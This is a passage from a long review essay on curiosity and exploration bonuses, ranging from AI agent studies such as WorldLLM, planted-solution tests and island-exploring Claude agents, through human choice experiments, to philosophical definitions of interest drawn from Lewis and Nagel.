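*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for finding results that a language model fails to predict. The environment is a text game in which water turns a seed into a plant, a baby cow needs one plant to grow up, and a baby elephant needs two. One language model predicts the result of each action, using a written list of hypotheses. A second proposes changes to the list, and the system mostly keeps those that make the observed results more probable. A small neural network chooses the actions and receives a surprise bonus when the first model, using the current hypotheses, predicts a result badly.

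Without hypotheses, the predicting model never had the correct result of watering a seed among its top three guesses. With hypotheses from the surprise-driven system, it did 74% of the time, compared with 18% when the actions were random. It still predicted the results of feeding animals poorly, at 2% for small animals and 29% for large ones.

A learning-progress bonus did far worse than surprise, reaching 3% for watering seeds, because the network spent most of its time walking from object to object. The progress estimates for single actions were too noisy to guide it. When the researchers averaged progress over types of action they had defined by hand, the figure rose to 40%. Surprise may also have had an unusual advantage, since the most elaborate actions in this game had the longest and least predictable results. Levy and colleagues don't expect this pattern in more complex environments.

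In this system, the bonus fills the approach role through ordinary reward learning, as it did in the maze. The system also has something like interest's effect on memory. The model that rewrites the list of hypotheses receives the episodes that the old list predicted worst, so surprising events have extra influence on the new list. This effect comes from a separate component rather than the bonus, as with surprise-driven replay. The hypotheses were also fragile, and no longer helped at all with growing plants or animals when the researchers reworded the game's messages.

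### Conditions for calling an agent curious

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that meet four conditions. It suggests a behavioural test for each condition, for use on systems whose workings are hidden. In the last test, a model's context is the text it currently has as input.

| Condition | Test |
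|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | It states the result of an action in advance, and the experimenter compares this with what happens |
| The predictions improve through the current interaction | After a set of observations, its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't get them |
| It chooses actions for what they are likely to teach it | Of two actions about equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative, and stops doing so when the experimenter removes the signal that rewards learning |
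| It keeps the improvement | Its accuracy survives the clearing of its context if its stored notes remain, but not if the experimenter deletes those too |

A fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, proposed early versions of both the surprise bonus and the learning-progress bonus in 1991. The conditions come mainly from that line of work rather than from experiments on people.

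The first of the two bonuses, which rewards unusual answers, fails the first condition because it concerns the model's own output. WorldLLM meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because people defined what its hypotheses could be about.

One objection is that language models already learn from their context. An agent's predictions improve as observations accumulate there, even though the model's weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't satisfy the other two. It fails the third because nothing leads the agent to choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the fourth because the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

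The fourth condition makes sense for a research assistant, but it is too strict for momentary interest. A man with severe amnesia can be interested in a clock in a shop window even if he forgets it minutes later. The third condition is closer to what interest does, but we need experiments to tell whether a given language model fails it. The paper also says that when a system's workings are hidden, we should conclude that nobody has yet shown it to be curious, which is weaker than the paper's headline claim that current agents only explore at random.

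### Rewarding what the context teaches

An engineer could try to meet the third condition by rewarding an agent for whatever improves a model's predictions in context. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) did this with two networks. They trained the first to predict new observations from the examples in its context, then froze it. The second, a policy, chose which observations to collect. Its bonus for an observation was how much better the first network's later predictions were with that observation than with it masked.

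They tested this bonus, another learning-progress bonus and a surprise bonus in three settings. In one, the policy measured points on a map to work out a hidden function, and some tiles gave noisy readings. The other two were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game about which potions transform which stones. Each game also had a noisy version, in which one colour or one kind of stone gave random results.

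In all three noisy settings, the policies trained on surprise did worse than choosing at random, while both learning-progress bonuses still performed well. In Mastermind without noise, training on surprise worked about as well as training the policy directly to find the code.

In these settings, the result of one trial doesn't depend on the result of the last. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such cases their bonus approaches true information gain as the record gets longer. They also prove that when each state of the world depends on the one before, no bonus calculated from finitely many of the frozen network's predictions can equal information gain in every environment.

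Suppose, for example, that a trapdoor drops an agent into a random room of a building whose layout it knows perfectly. Seeing which room it has landed in teaches the agent nothing about the building, but it helps the agent predict what is behind the next door, so the agent earns a bonus. It could keep earning bonuses by jumping through the trapdoor again and again.

The policies show that learning from context can supply a usable learning-progress bonus, at least for separate trials. But the researchers built and trained the networks specifically for these problems, so the results aren't evidence that general-purpose language models choose actions this way.

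### Agents that ignore what they find

General-purpose models often fail at an earlier step because they don't follow up on something unexpected that is already in front of them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete task solutions where agents would come across them. They used a file called "solution" for command-line tasks and, for everyday tasks such as managing email, a command whose description said it returned the complete solution.

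In the command-line tasks, three models came across the file in about 80% of attempts, but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In the everyday tasks, an open model from OpenAI saw the description in 97.5% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%.

The agents might have suspected a trap. To check, the researchers had GLM-4.7, one of the tested models, read its own written reasoning and the OpenAI model's from attempts where they had left the solution alone. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. The reasoning usually either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it only in passing. The OpenAI model was able to use the file, and did so 95% of the time when told to.

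Adding "Be curious" and a warning not to assume the given approach was best raised the rate of use only from 29% to 30%. An instruction to investigate every file raised it to 37%. So telling a model to be curious may do very little, at least while it has a task to finish.

The agent had already received the solution as one line in a longer text, so it failed to notice something within a single view, which is also where exploration bonuses help least. But a solution to one's own task is useful whether or not it is interesting, and the experiment can't separate usefulness from interest. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

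### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with no assigned task. They connected a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with high platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. It received no score, reward or bonus, and the model itself never changed. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each. Every hour, a program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but left the agent's notes.

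Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, one of them only in its last hour. Four built towers of ten or more blocks. One agent spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. It also noticed that blocks thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, and guessed that they inherited the agent's speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should go less high than usual, and it did when the agent tried it. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator worked this way.

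The agents then had an hour for each of four tasks they had never been set, as did thirteen new copies with empty notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones, and more of them threw a block onto it from the ground. They were no better at building a single tall tower.

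The agents stored this learning in their notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed about the same. This is close to Amayuelas and colleagues' fourth test, except that it measures success at tasks instead of the accuracy of predictions.

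Notes could also discourage an agent. One agent wrote that jumping barely lifted it and that climbing was a "dead end". It never got onto a platform in thirty hours, and spent most of that time laying out pictures on the ground, such as a butterfly and a sailboat. The clock collector might give up in the same way if he wrongly decides that the mathematics is beyond him.

All thirteen Claude agents had a file describing them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Five more Claude agents ran without this file and with much shorter instructions, and the range of their activities was not clearly different. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the file but did far fewer kinds of things. Claude agents therefore did not need the description to pursue a wide range of activities, and it was not enough to make the other agents do so, although groups of five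 are too small to reveal modest differences.

Even without the description, the agents had some encouragement. Their notes file was blank except for instructions to label hypotheses and record what would confirm or refute them, which came close to asking them to experiment. Whenever an agent stopped, it received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

That message makes the runs poor evidence of persistence. Cloos and colleagues added the hourly resets because agents left running for several hours became less active and fell into loops of doing nothing. People absorbed in a hobby don't usually need reminders to continue. The resets also make it hard to tell whether an agent dropped an activity because it had nothing left to learn from it or because its context had been wiped.

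The runs show that an agent can explore, experiment and return to unfinished projects while nothing is computing a bonus. They don't rule out a bonus during training, because a policy trained with one behaves the same after the bonus is removed, and the experiment doesn't reveal how Anthropic trained the model.

It is also unclear why the agents behaved this way. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents weren't just replaying memorized examples, since the island was new to them and they learned useful things about it. That seems right, but a model could also have learned from human writing how curious people generally behave, and applied that pattern to the island. Learning real facts about the island doesn't rule this out, because an actor playing a curious castaway would learn them too.

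Amayuelas and colleagues' third test would help. An experimenter could offer an agent two activities, one of which it had already mastered, and see whether it chose the other. The second half of the test is to remove the signal that rewards learning. This would be harder because nobody knows whether the model contains such a signal or where to look for it.

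## Studies that compare people with the algorithms

Psychologists have let people choose between activities they have mastered and ones they haven't, and checked which bonus formula best predicts their choices.

The usual method is to calculate an appeal $U$ for each option from the formula, and then turn the appeals into probabilities:

$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_j e^{U_j}}$$

If one of four options has an appeal of 1 and the others have 0, the formula predicts that the person will pick it 48% of the time. The researchers adjust the formula's weights to make a person's actual choices as probable as possible, then check whether another formula does better.

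### Choosing what to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues had 382 adults play a guessing game online. On each turn, the player picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. For example, a monster with a big flame might like fries and one with a small flame might like salad. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random for each guess. After 15 practice guesses with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose any family they liked.

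The experimenters told roughly half the players to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Players without this instruction spent 23% of their turns there and 33% on the easiest family. Wanting to do well evidently drew people towards the one family they couldn't learn, presumably because they kept getting it wrong.

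Ten and colleagues gave each family an appeal with two parts:

$$U = w_1 \times \text{recent success} + w_2 \times \text{recent progress}$$

Recent success is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses about that family. Recent progress is the change in that share from the earlier to the later of those guesses. For more than 70% of players in each group, the formula combining the two predicted choices better than either alone, even after a penalty for the extra weight. The reported scores imply that it gave a typical choice a probability of about 38%, which is clearly better than the 25% for picking at random but leaves much of the players' behavior unexplained.

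The study also doesn't show that most people seek progress. On a normalized scale, the weight on progress averaged only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave families they were getting better at. Of the players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong.

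Players also reported more interest in the families they had spent more time on. This is one of the few results about interest itself in this line of research, but players gave the ratings after playing, so the time they had spent could have influenced their answers.

### Choosing when to leave

Earlier experimenters looked for an effect of learning progress and did not find one. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (2014), people moved from easier games to harder ones, liked new games, and tried the hardest games even when these were far beyond their skill. How much they said they had improved did not predict what they played next. But people may misjudge their own improvement, so in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues calculated it from participants' errors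 instead.

The study's 55 adults played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. A character went behind a long hedge, the player clicked where it might come out, and it reappeared. One character came out at widely scattered points around the same area. Another came out close to one spot but often switched to a new spot, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever they liked and won nothing for a good guess. Progress was the fall in a player's error from one guess to the next.

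Each standard deviation of extra progress lowered the odds of leaving a character by 12%. This is a small effect, which would reduce a 10% chance of leaving to about 9%. Novelty had no clear effect on when players left a character, but it had a large effect on which one they chose next. If two characters were otherwise equally attractive, an advantage of one standard deviation in novelty raised the chance of choosing a character from 50% to 71%, while the same advantage in expected progress raised it to 56%. Novelty's effect on these choices weakened as the game went on.

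There is a simpler explanation for the result on leaving. This formula gives a high value for progress whenever the latest guess was good, so someone who stayed after a good guess and left after a bad one would seem to be following progress even if they weren't keeping track of it.

*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that included the size of the error as a rival predictor. In it, 102 children played a touchscreen version of the game, and the analysis covered the 87 who had played enough with every character. The size of the error predicted neither when children left nor what they chose next. Novelty and expected progress both predicted the next choice, raising the chance from 50% to 57% and 59% respectively, though the result for progress was only just statistically significant.

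Children who got better at the game were, like the adults, more likely to leave a character when their progress was low. Children who didn't get better did not show this pattern. The paper describes their behavior inconsistently, but its figures suggest that they left more readily when they were making progress. They also tended to stay with familiar characters. Poli and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since staying with familiar characters might have kept these children from learning.

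An average over a group can hide differences like this, so the formula that fits a group best may describe some of its members badly. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) argues that researchers can properly identify the mechanisms of exploration only if they account for how people differ.

Which kind of progress people follow is also unsettled. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, object to the formula that Poli and colleagues favour and propose ignoring the sign of the change. The two versions differ when predictions suddenly get worse, for example because a character has moved to a new hiding place. The original formula then gives negative progress, which is a reason to leave, while the version without the sign gives a reason to stay. Chartouny and colleagues say that telling the versions apart will require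 new experiments.

### People and random novelty

Surprise bonuses are often criticized for trapping agents in front of noise that wouldn't trap a sensible person. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better.

The analysis covered 57 people who clicked through a network of pictures. Each picture had three discs under it, and each disc led to another picture. Visiting six pictures in the right order led to a cash prize, while wrong turns led to two trap pictures and from there back to the start. At the fourth picture, one disc led to one of fifty other pictures, chosen at random. From any of the fifty, one disc led back to the main route and the other two led to another random picture. This part of the network closely resembles the television in Burda and colleagues' maze.

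Players had to reach a prize five times, and knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. In practice each player could reach only one, because the chance of getting either of the others was around one in a hundred million. The experimenters chose that prize at random. Players who had found 2 francs therefore had a reason to keep looking for something better, unlike those who had found 4.

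The 2-franc players searched longest and kept going back to the random pictures, with no sign of decline over four more rounds. Some of the 4-franc players went back too. More than half of all the players could afterwards draw the complete route to the prize, so being lost doesn't alone explain why players went back.

To find out what was attracting people, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents that learned one set of value estimates for money and another for a bonus, and chose by a weighted sum of the two. One agent got its bonus for novelty (how rarely a picture had come up), another for information gain and a third for surprise. A fourth agent had no bonus. They fitted each agent to two-thirds of the players and tested it on the remaining third. The novelty-seeking agent predicted choices best, getting over 40% right in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33%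 for guessing. The agent seeking information gain came second.

So noise can hold people's attention as well as trap machines, and surprise isn't the best explanation of its effect on people. Novelty could explain it, because each of the fifty pictures stays fairly rare. After a hundred random clicks, a player has seen each one only about twice.

It is less clear how foolish the players were. Someone who has found 2 francs and knows about a prize of 4 has good reason to keep looking, and the prize might have been hidden among the random pictures. Extra clicks took only time. The pictures were also real images rather than static, and Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the experience to scrolling through social media. These reasons don't explain the behavior of the 4-franc players very well, though.

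People also pursue novelty when doing so lowers their expected reward. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (2025) describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that gave a reward half the time or a new one that, judging by their experience, would give a reward only 20% of the time. They chose the new one on more than 40% of trials.

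These experiments measured choices, and the players may have chosen the random pictures without finding them interesting. In the adults' hide-and-seek game, people tended to name the most erratic character as their least favourite. People can keep returning to something without enjoying it. Still, if people are also attracted to noise, an agent's attraction to it is weaker evidence that the agent lacks something like interest.

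### People and agents in the same games

Studies can compare people with agents by fitting a formula to people's choices, or by having both play the same game and checking whether they end up in the same places.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, did this with recordings from three Atari games and Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. As in Go-Explore, screens that looked alike when shrunk counted as one. An agent's similarity to people was then

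$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of screens that both reached}}{\text{number of screens that either reached}}$$

Across 26 combinations of agent and game, an agent's similarity to people had a correlation of 0.89 with the variety of screens it had seen, which a novelty bonus encourages. The correlation with information gain was 0.79. Game score and empowerment (the agent's influence over what it saw) had lower correlations, both about 0.67.

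These correlations compare the agents by how human-like they were, but none was very human-like. In Breakout, the best agents had a similarity of about 3.5%, and in Minecraft none reached 0.01%. This is partly because the agents played for vastly longer than the people and so reached many more screens that no person had reached. One agent never pressed a button and came last or nearly last on every measure, which strengthens all the correlations. Matusch and colleagues also say they don't know what instructions the human players received, so some players may have been trying to win rather than explore.

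In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over what the buttons did in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and let them play for up to twenty minutes without a goal or a visible score. The researchers counted achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and trained agents on the same game.

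Adults explored better than the agents with exploration bonuses on all five measures. The agents needed more than a hundred times as much experience to reach a similar level. But the people had an advantage, because over half the adults and three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft and could guess that wood would be useful.

The people who experienced a greater variety of situations and had more influence over their surroundings also achieved more. Information gain showed no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can learn a lot by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing. This result is compatible with the earlier correlation of 0.79, which concerned which agents resembled people rather than which people did well.

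New situations and control over the world may accompany success without being what motivates children. A child who sets out to make a pickaxe will get both along the way, even if neither was her aim. Children who more often voiced a goal to themselves as they played, such as needing some stone, reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. This is a hint that their goals motivated them, but the analysis included only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call it preliminary.

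### Why the experiments disagree

People seem to follow learning progress in one experiment and novelty in another, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six bonuses in 135 kinds of artificial environment. They measured how quickly each agent found every location, how accurate its map became, and how evenly it spread its visits. Spreading visits evenly matters in a changing world, where an agent that neglects a place may miss something new there.

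Information gain was generally the best bonus for finding every location and building an accurate map, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. Empowerment did badly at all three. An agent can't predict what its actions will do in unexplored places, so those places seem to offer it little influence and it stays where it is.

Novelty was among the best bonuses for finding every location when the locations formed a single line with many ways to fall into a trap, but among the worst when the path kept branching. A novelty-seeking agent may pass over an action it has never tried for one it knows will lead somewhere it has rarely been, so it misses whole branches.

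In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), novelty-seeking explained people's choices in a maze better than surprise-seeking or uncertainty-seeking did. But that maze was very like the single line with traps, where novelty-seeking works well, so Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment in a maze with branches. If people switched to something closer to information gain there, they would be adapting their exploration to the task, and no single bonus would describe them. *Novelty is not surprise* notes that novelty-seeking is a natural way to look for a known prize, while someone asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty.

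A bonus made of equal parts novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures in every kind of environment. This fits the hide-and-seek experiments, in which adults and children chose by both novelty and expected progress. The match doesn't show that people evolved this mixture because it works, since the simulated environments may not resemble the ones in which people evolved.

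In the preprint of *Merits of Curiosity*, surprise-seeking agents settled in the noisiest room after they had finished learning. Agents seeking information gain drifted towards acting at random, because once the bonus had gone, no action was worth more than any other. A person in that position would probably stop playing, which these agents could not do.

### What a good fit can establish

When a formula predicts people's choices, that is evidence that people respond to something like the quantity in the formula. These experiments provide such evidence for two of the five roles of interest. The formulas predict what people approach and, to a lesser extent, when they leave, which is how fading interest shows up in behaviour.

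However, a fit only ranks the formulas that the researchers tried. Modirshanechi and colleagues' model has about thirty adjustable numbers, and they say they can't confidently claim that it reflects the real process in people's heads. They regard it more as a summary of thousands of clicks. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), which used deep neural networks to predict people's choices in over a million trials of a simpler task, suggests that some human exploration is truly random. If so, even a perfect account of what people seek would mispredict many of their choices.

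The models also differ in how the bonus affects behaviour. In Ten and colleagues' formula, progress directly affects the choice. The formula does not include learned expectations of reward from each family of monsters that carry over to later choices, as an agent's value estimates do. Its fit therefore supports the idea that people respond to progress, but hardly tests whether they do so through ordinary reward learning. Modirshanechi and colleagues' model includes such learning, so its success is somewhat better evidence on that point.

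Brain scans can provide evidence about exploration bonuses that people's choices alone can't. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), the model that best fitted people's choices gave unfamiliar options a higher initial value. This novelty bonus was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, the area that Lau and colleagues later linked to acting on curiosity and hunger. Signals related to novelty and to reward overlapped there, as one would expect if the brain added a novelty bonus to its estimates of reward. The scans could have contradicted the bonus theory and didn't, though overlap in one area isn't enough to establish it.

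The fits provide little evidence about persistence. Ten and colleagues' players had to complete all 250 turns, so they could change families but not give up, and in the children's hide-and-seek game a researcher encouraged children who had stopped to continue. Crafter players were free to quit, and some of the children who did so had been making very rapid progress. A learning-progress bonus would have kept an agent playing at that point. The children may have been tired, or their parents may have wanted to leave the museum hosting the experiment, but the formula includes neither factor.

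These studies almost never test memory. Modirshanechi and colleagues came closest when they asked players to draw the network from memory, including one of the fifty random pictures. Players who connected that picture correctly had seen it more often than those who didn't. Seeing it more often is enough to explain why they remembered it, whether or not it interested them.

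## Whether a coarse functional role is enough to call an agent interested

An agent with a good exploration bonus heads for what it can learn and moves on once it has learned it. A functionalist therefore has some reason to call it interested. The strength of that reason depends on what belongs in the functional role of interest and how closely an agent has to match it. The philosopher David Lewis developed a method for answering both questions, though it leaves part of the second open.

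### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, begins with a murder in a country house. A detective tells everyone in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that X fired three shots, that Y set a time bomb, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, so they know only what the detective has said about them. They could remove the names and read the story as "there are three people such that the first fired three shots, the second set a bomb, and so on", and it would explain just as much. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other trio, the listeners have to accept that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard, because this follows from what the names meant.

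Lewis treats words like "pain" in the same way. The story now consists of commonplaces, the things everyone knows about what causes mental states and what they lead people to do. To define a state, we collect the commonplaces about it, replace its name with a variable, and give the name to whatever makes the resulting sentence true. In people this would be some state of the brain, but Lewis allows that a different kind of state might make the sentence true in another creature. He calls it a myth that anyone invented mental words this way, but thinks our words mean what they would have meant if the myth were true.

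Suppose the detective made a mistake, and Y really went to the attic at 11:37. The story is then not strictly true of anyone, but no one would conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. The names refer to the trio that fits the story best, provided it fits well enough and there is no tie. For mental states, Lewis allows for mistakes from the start by requiring only that most of the commonplaces hold.

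Lewis says in *Reduction of Mind* that a state can fit its name imperfectly and still deserve it, and that our use of words doesn't settle exactly how good the fit must be. His example is "dephlogisticated air", a term from a mistaken theory of burning. He supposes there is no right answer about whether it referred to oxygen or to nothing.

### A coarse definition

Suppose there are only three commonplaces about momentary interest: new things that one can learn about cause it, it makes one seek them out, and it wanes as one learns. Lewis's method then gives this definition:

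> An agent is interested in a thing if the thing has put the agent in a state that is typically caused by new, learnable things, makes the agent seek out the thing that caused it, and fades as the agent learns about that thing.

The definition of "interested" no longer uses the word "interest". It still uses "learn", which for now can mean that the agent's predictions get better.

Imagine an agent that can visit three rooms. One has a blank wall, one a television showing static, and one a swinging pendulum. Its learning-progress bonus is its prediction error on the previous visit to a room minus its error on this visit. For the blank wall, the error is zero from the start. For the static, it stays at about 8. For the pendulum, it starts at 8 and halves with each visit. If the learning rate is one half and we ignore later rewards, the agent's value estimate for the pendulum room changes like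 this:

| Visit to the pendulum | Prediction error | Bonus | Value estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Only the pendulum, which is new and learnable, produces a bonus, so the estimates for the other two rooms stay at about zero and the agent meets the first condition. After the agent has entered the pendulum room twice by chance, its estimate for that room is the highest of the three and it tends to go back, which meets the second condition. As its predictions improve, the bonus shrinks and the estimate falls with it, which meets the third. The agent is therefore interested in the pendulum by the coarse definition.

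It is less clear which of the agent's states is the interest. The bonus follows the learning more closely, but the value estimate guides the choices, and the estimate is still 2 after the third visit, although the bonus has halved. In 1972 Lewis held that a name refers to nothing if two candidates tie for the nearest fit to its role. He later leaned towards saying that it refers ambiguously to both. One could also count the bonus and the estimate as a single state, since they work together.

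The definition doesn't apply to an agent that has stopped training, because nothing in it would wane.

### The five-role definition

Psychologists credit interest with more than the coarse definition includes. A fuller definition would be:

> An agent is interested in a thing if the thing has put it in a state S that has the following causes and effects. S is typically caused by things that are new and that the agent feels able to understand. S directs the agent's attention to the thing, makes the agent approach and explore it, keeps the agent exploring when this is hard or unrewarded, and strengthens its memory of the thing. S wanes as the agent masters the thing.

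A bonus alone can produce the approach and the fading in trained agents, and it can direct attention if looking is one of the agent's actions. It does little for persistence and has no direct effect on memory. Such an agent could still come near enough to satisfying the definition under Lewis's method, if we set aside whether any agent feels able to understand a thing.

The simplest test is to count the effects, and "most" of five is at least three. The agent that turned its head to watch moving spheres had attention, approach and fading, so it passes. An otherwise identical agent with a fixed camera has only two and fails. It would be odd if fitting a motor to its camera could make an agent interested.

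Counting also makes interest hard to distinguish from other states. A person who is afraid of a spider attends to it closely and remembers it well, and the fear often fades as the spider becomes familiar. Fear therefore has three of the five effects of interest, even though the person backs away. Ned Block makes the general point in *Troubles with Functionalism* that requiring only most of the commonplaces may make it harder to tell mental states apart. Fear and interest usually have different causes, but an odd noise in the cellar can be new, possible to understand, and still frightening.

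Some effects therefore seem to deserve more weight than others. The following weights are invented, but someone might defend each of them. The percentages are the share of the total weight that each agent earns.

| Weighting | Agent that can turn its head | Agent with a fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All five effects count equally | 60% | 40% |
| Persistence and memory count triple, as a teacher might want | 33% | 22% |
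| Approach and fading count triple, as an engineer might want | 78% | 67% |

If the pass mark is one half, both agents count as interested under the engineer's weights and neither does under the teacher's, although neither agent has changed between the rows.

Lewis's method helps somewhat, because it allows a commonplace to be so important that nothing which violates it even nearly fills the role. But someone has to say which commonplaces are that important. *Naming the Colours* discusses the same difficulty for colour words. Nobody has written down the everyday theory of colour, so we have no sharp way to tell its essential parts from its provisional ones, and there is no hidden fact to discover about which parts are which.

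A man with amnesia can be interested in a clock that he will soon forget, and a paralysed woman can be interested in one that she can't approach. These cases are weaker support for calling the agents interested than one might expect, because Lewis defines a mental state by the role it typically fills and accepts exceptions. The man's interest is the kind of state that typically strengthens memory in people, but his amnesia blocks that effect. If a kind of agent never remembers things better because it earned a bonus from them, its members aren't exceptions like him, since the bonus doesn't typically strengthen memory in that kind of agent.

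Adding components raises a different problem, because the definition requires one state to have all five effects. An agent might have a bonus that makes it approach new things, a replay rule that strengthens its memory of surprising ones, and an archive that keeps it returning to difficult places. Three separate components would then produce all the right behaviour. An engineer could reduce this separation by having the bonus itself determine what the agent replays and how long it keeps trying.

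The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) contrasts functionalists with interpretationists, who treat a desire as a state of the whole creature. On their view, a creature has a desire if it shows enough of the right behaviour, however it is arranged inside. An interpretationist about interest could therefore count the agent with three components as interested.

### Whether the agent really learns

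So far, "learn" has meant only that predictions improve. If the word is a metaphor when applied to agents, calling them interested may be one too. In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) gives a reason to take "learn" literally, as part of an argument that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake.

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel finds this desire in many animals. When experimenters kept rats without food for a day and then returned them to cages with fresh bedding, the rats explored the bedding before they ate. Octopuses handled plastic toys as often when well fed as when hungry, which suggests they hadn't mistaken the toys for food.

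The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees that animals, even bees, are curious, but has argued that an animal with no concept of knowledge can't desire knowledge. Nagel answers with a comparison to thirst. An animal drinks because neurons in its forebrain respond to the concentration of ions. Thirst serves to maintain the fluid balance of the whole body, but the animal needs no concept of fluid balance. She thinks surprise works similarly. Animals learn by correcting their predictions when something violates their expectations. If surprise is also rewarding, they will seek out situations in which they learn. They only have to feel surprised to gain knowledge.

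Nagel takes knowledge to be a state that can exist only if what is known is true. Her main example of an agent with knowledge is AlphaZero, a chess program trained by playing against itself. Early in training, it might rank a bad move highly and win by luck, but over millions of games its opponents would exploit the mistake and the ranking would change. If it ends up ranking a move first, it often does so because the move is best, and the ranking would also be right in similar positions. Nagel concludes that in many positions AlphaZero knows which move to make.

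In the lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) says outright that reinforcement learners gain knowledge in the philosopher's sense of the word. She is more guarded in the longer work, where she explains in a note that she is following the field's custom of attributing mental states to agents, and that readers who think only living things have minds can treat the agents as useful models.

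Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues deny that these agents learn, because they think knowledge requires a justification that the learner can state. Nagel cites Cameron Buckner's reply that by this standard children don't really learn to walk or talk. This is a good reply, and it makes it easier to take the word "learn" literally in both definitions.

Filling a coarse functional role is not enough to make an agent interested. AlphaZero is rewarded only for the result of the game, and Nagel describes it as completely incurious. Chess provides frequent feedback, so an agent can learn it without being curious. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, a successor that also learned only from the score got no points after a million rounds of training. On Nagel's account, curiosity helps an agent gain knowledge faster, but an agent can have knowledge without it.

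Nagel's account of surprise also fits the surprise bonus less well than it may seem. She says that static isn't surprising, because we have no particular expectations about how the next frame will look. That may be true of the feeling, but static keeps the surprise bonus high. She also suggests that agents rewarded for surprise will learn to pass up coin flips for actions that lead to larger surprises later. But of the two coins, the fair one brought far more surprise in the long run than the learnable one, so agents needn't learn this. Nagel accepts that agents get stuck when they can generate noise themselves. If curiosity aims at knowledge, an information-gain or learning-progress bonus is a closer match.

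Nagel's account of curiosity is also harder to apply to agents than to animals. She can say that curiosity in animals is for gaining knowledge because natural selection favoured animals that learned quickly. But an engineer may have added an agent's exploration bonus only to get a higher score in a video game. Anyone extending her account to that agent has to explain why the bonus is for gaining knowledge rather than points.

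### Whether the agent wants anything

An interested person usually wants to see more of a thing. If "seek out" in the definitions implies wanting, an agent that merely ends up in the pendulum room might not count as interested. On the most common theory of desire, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea, so an agent with no beliefs would have no desires.

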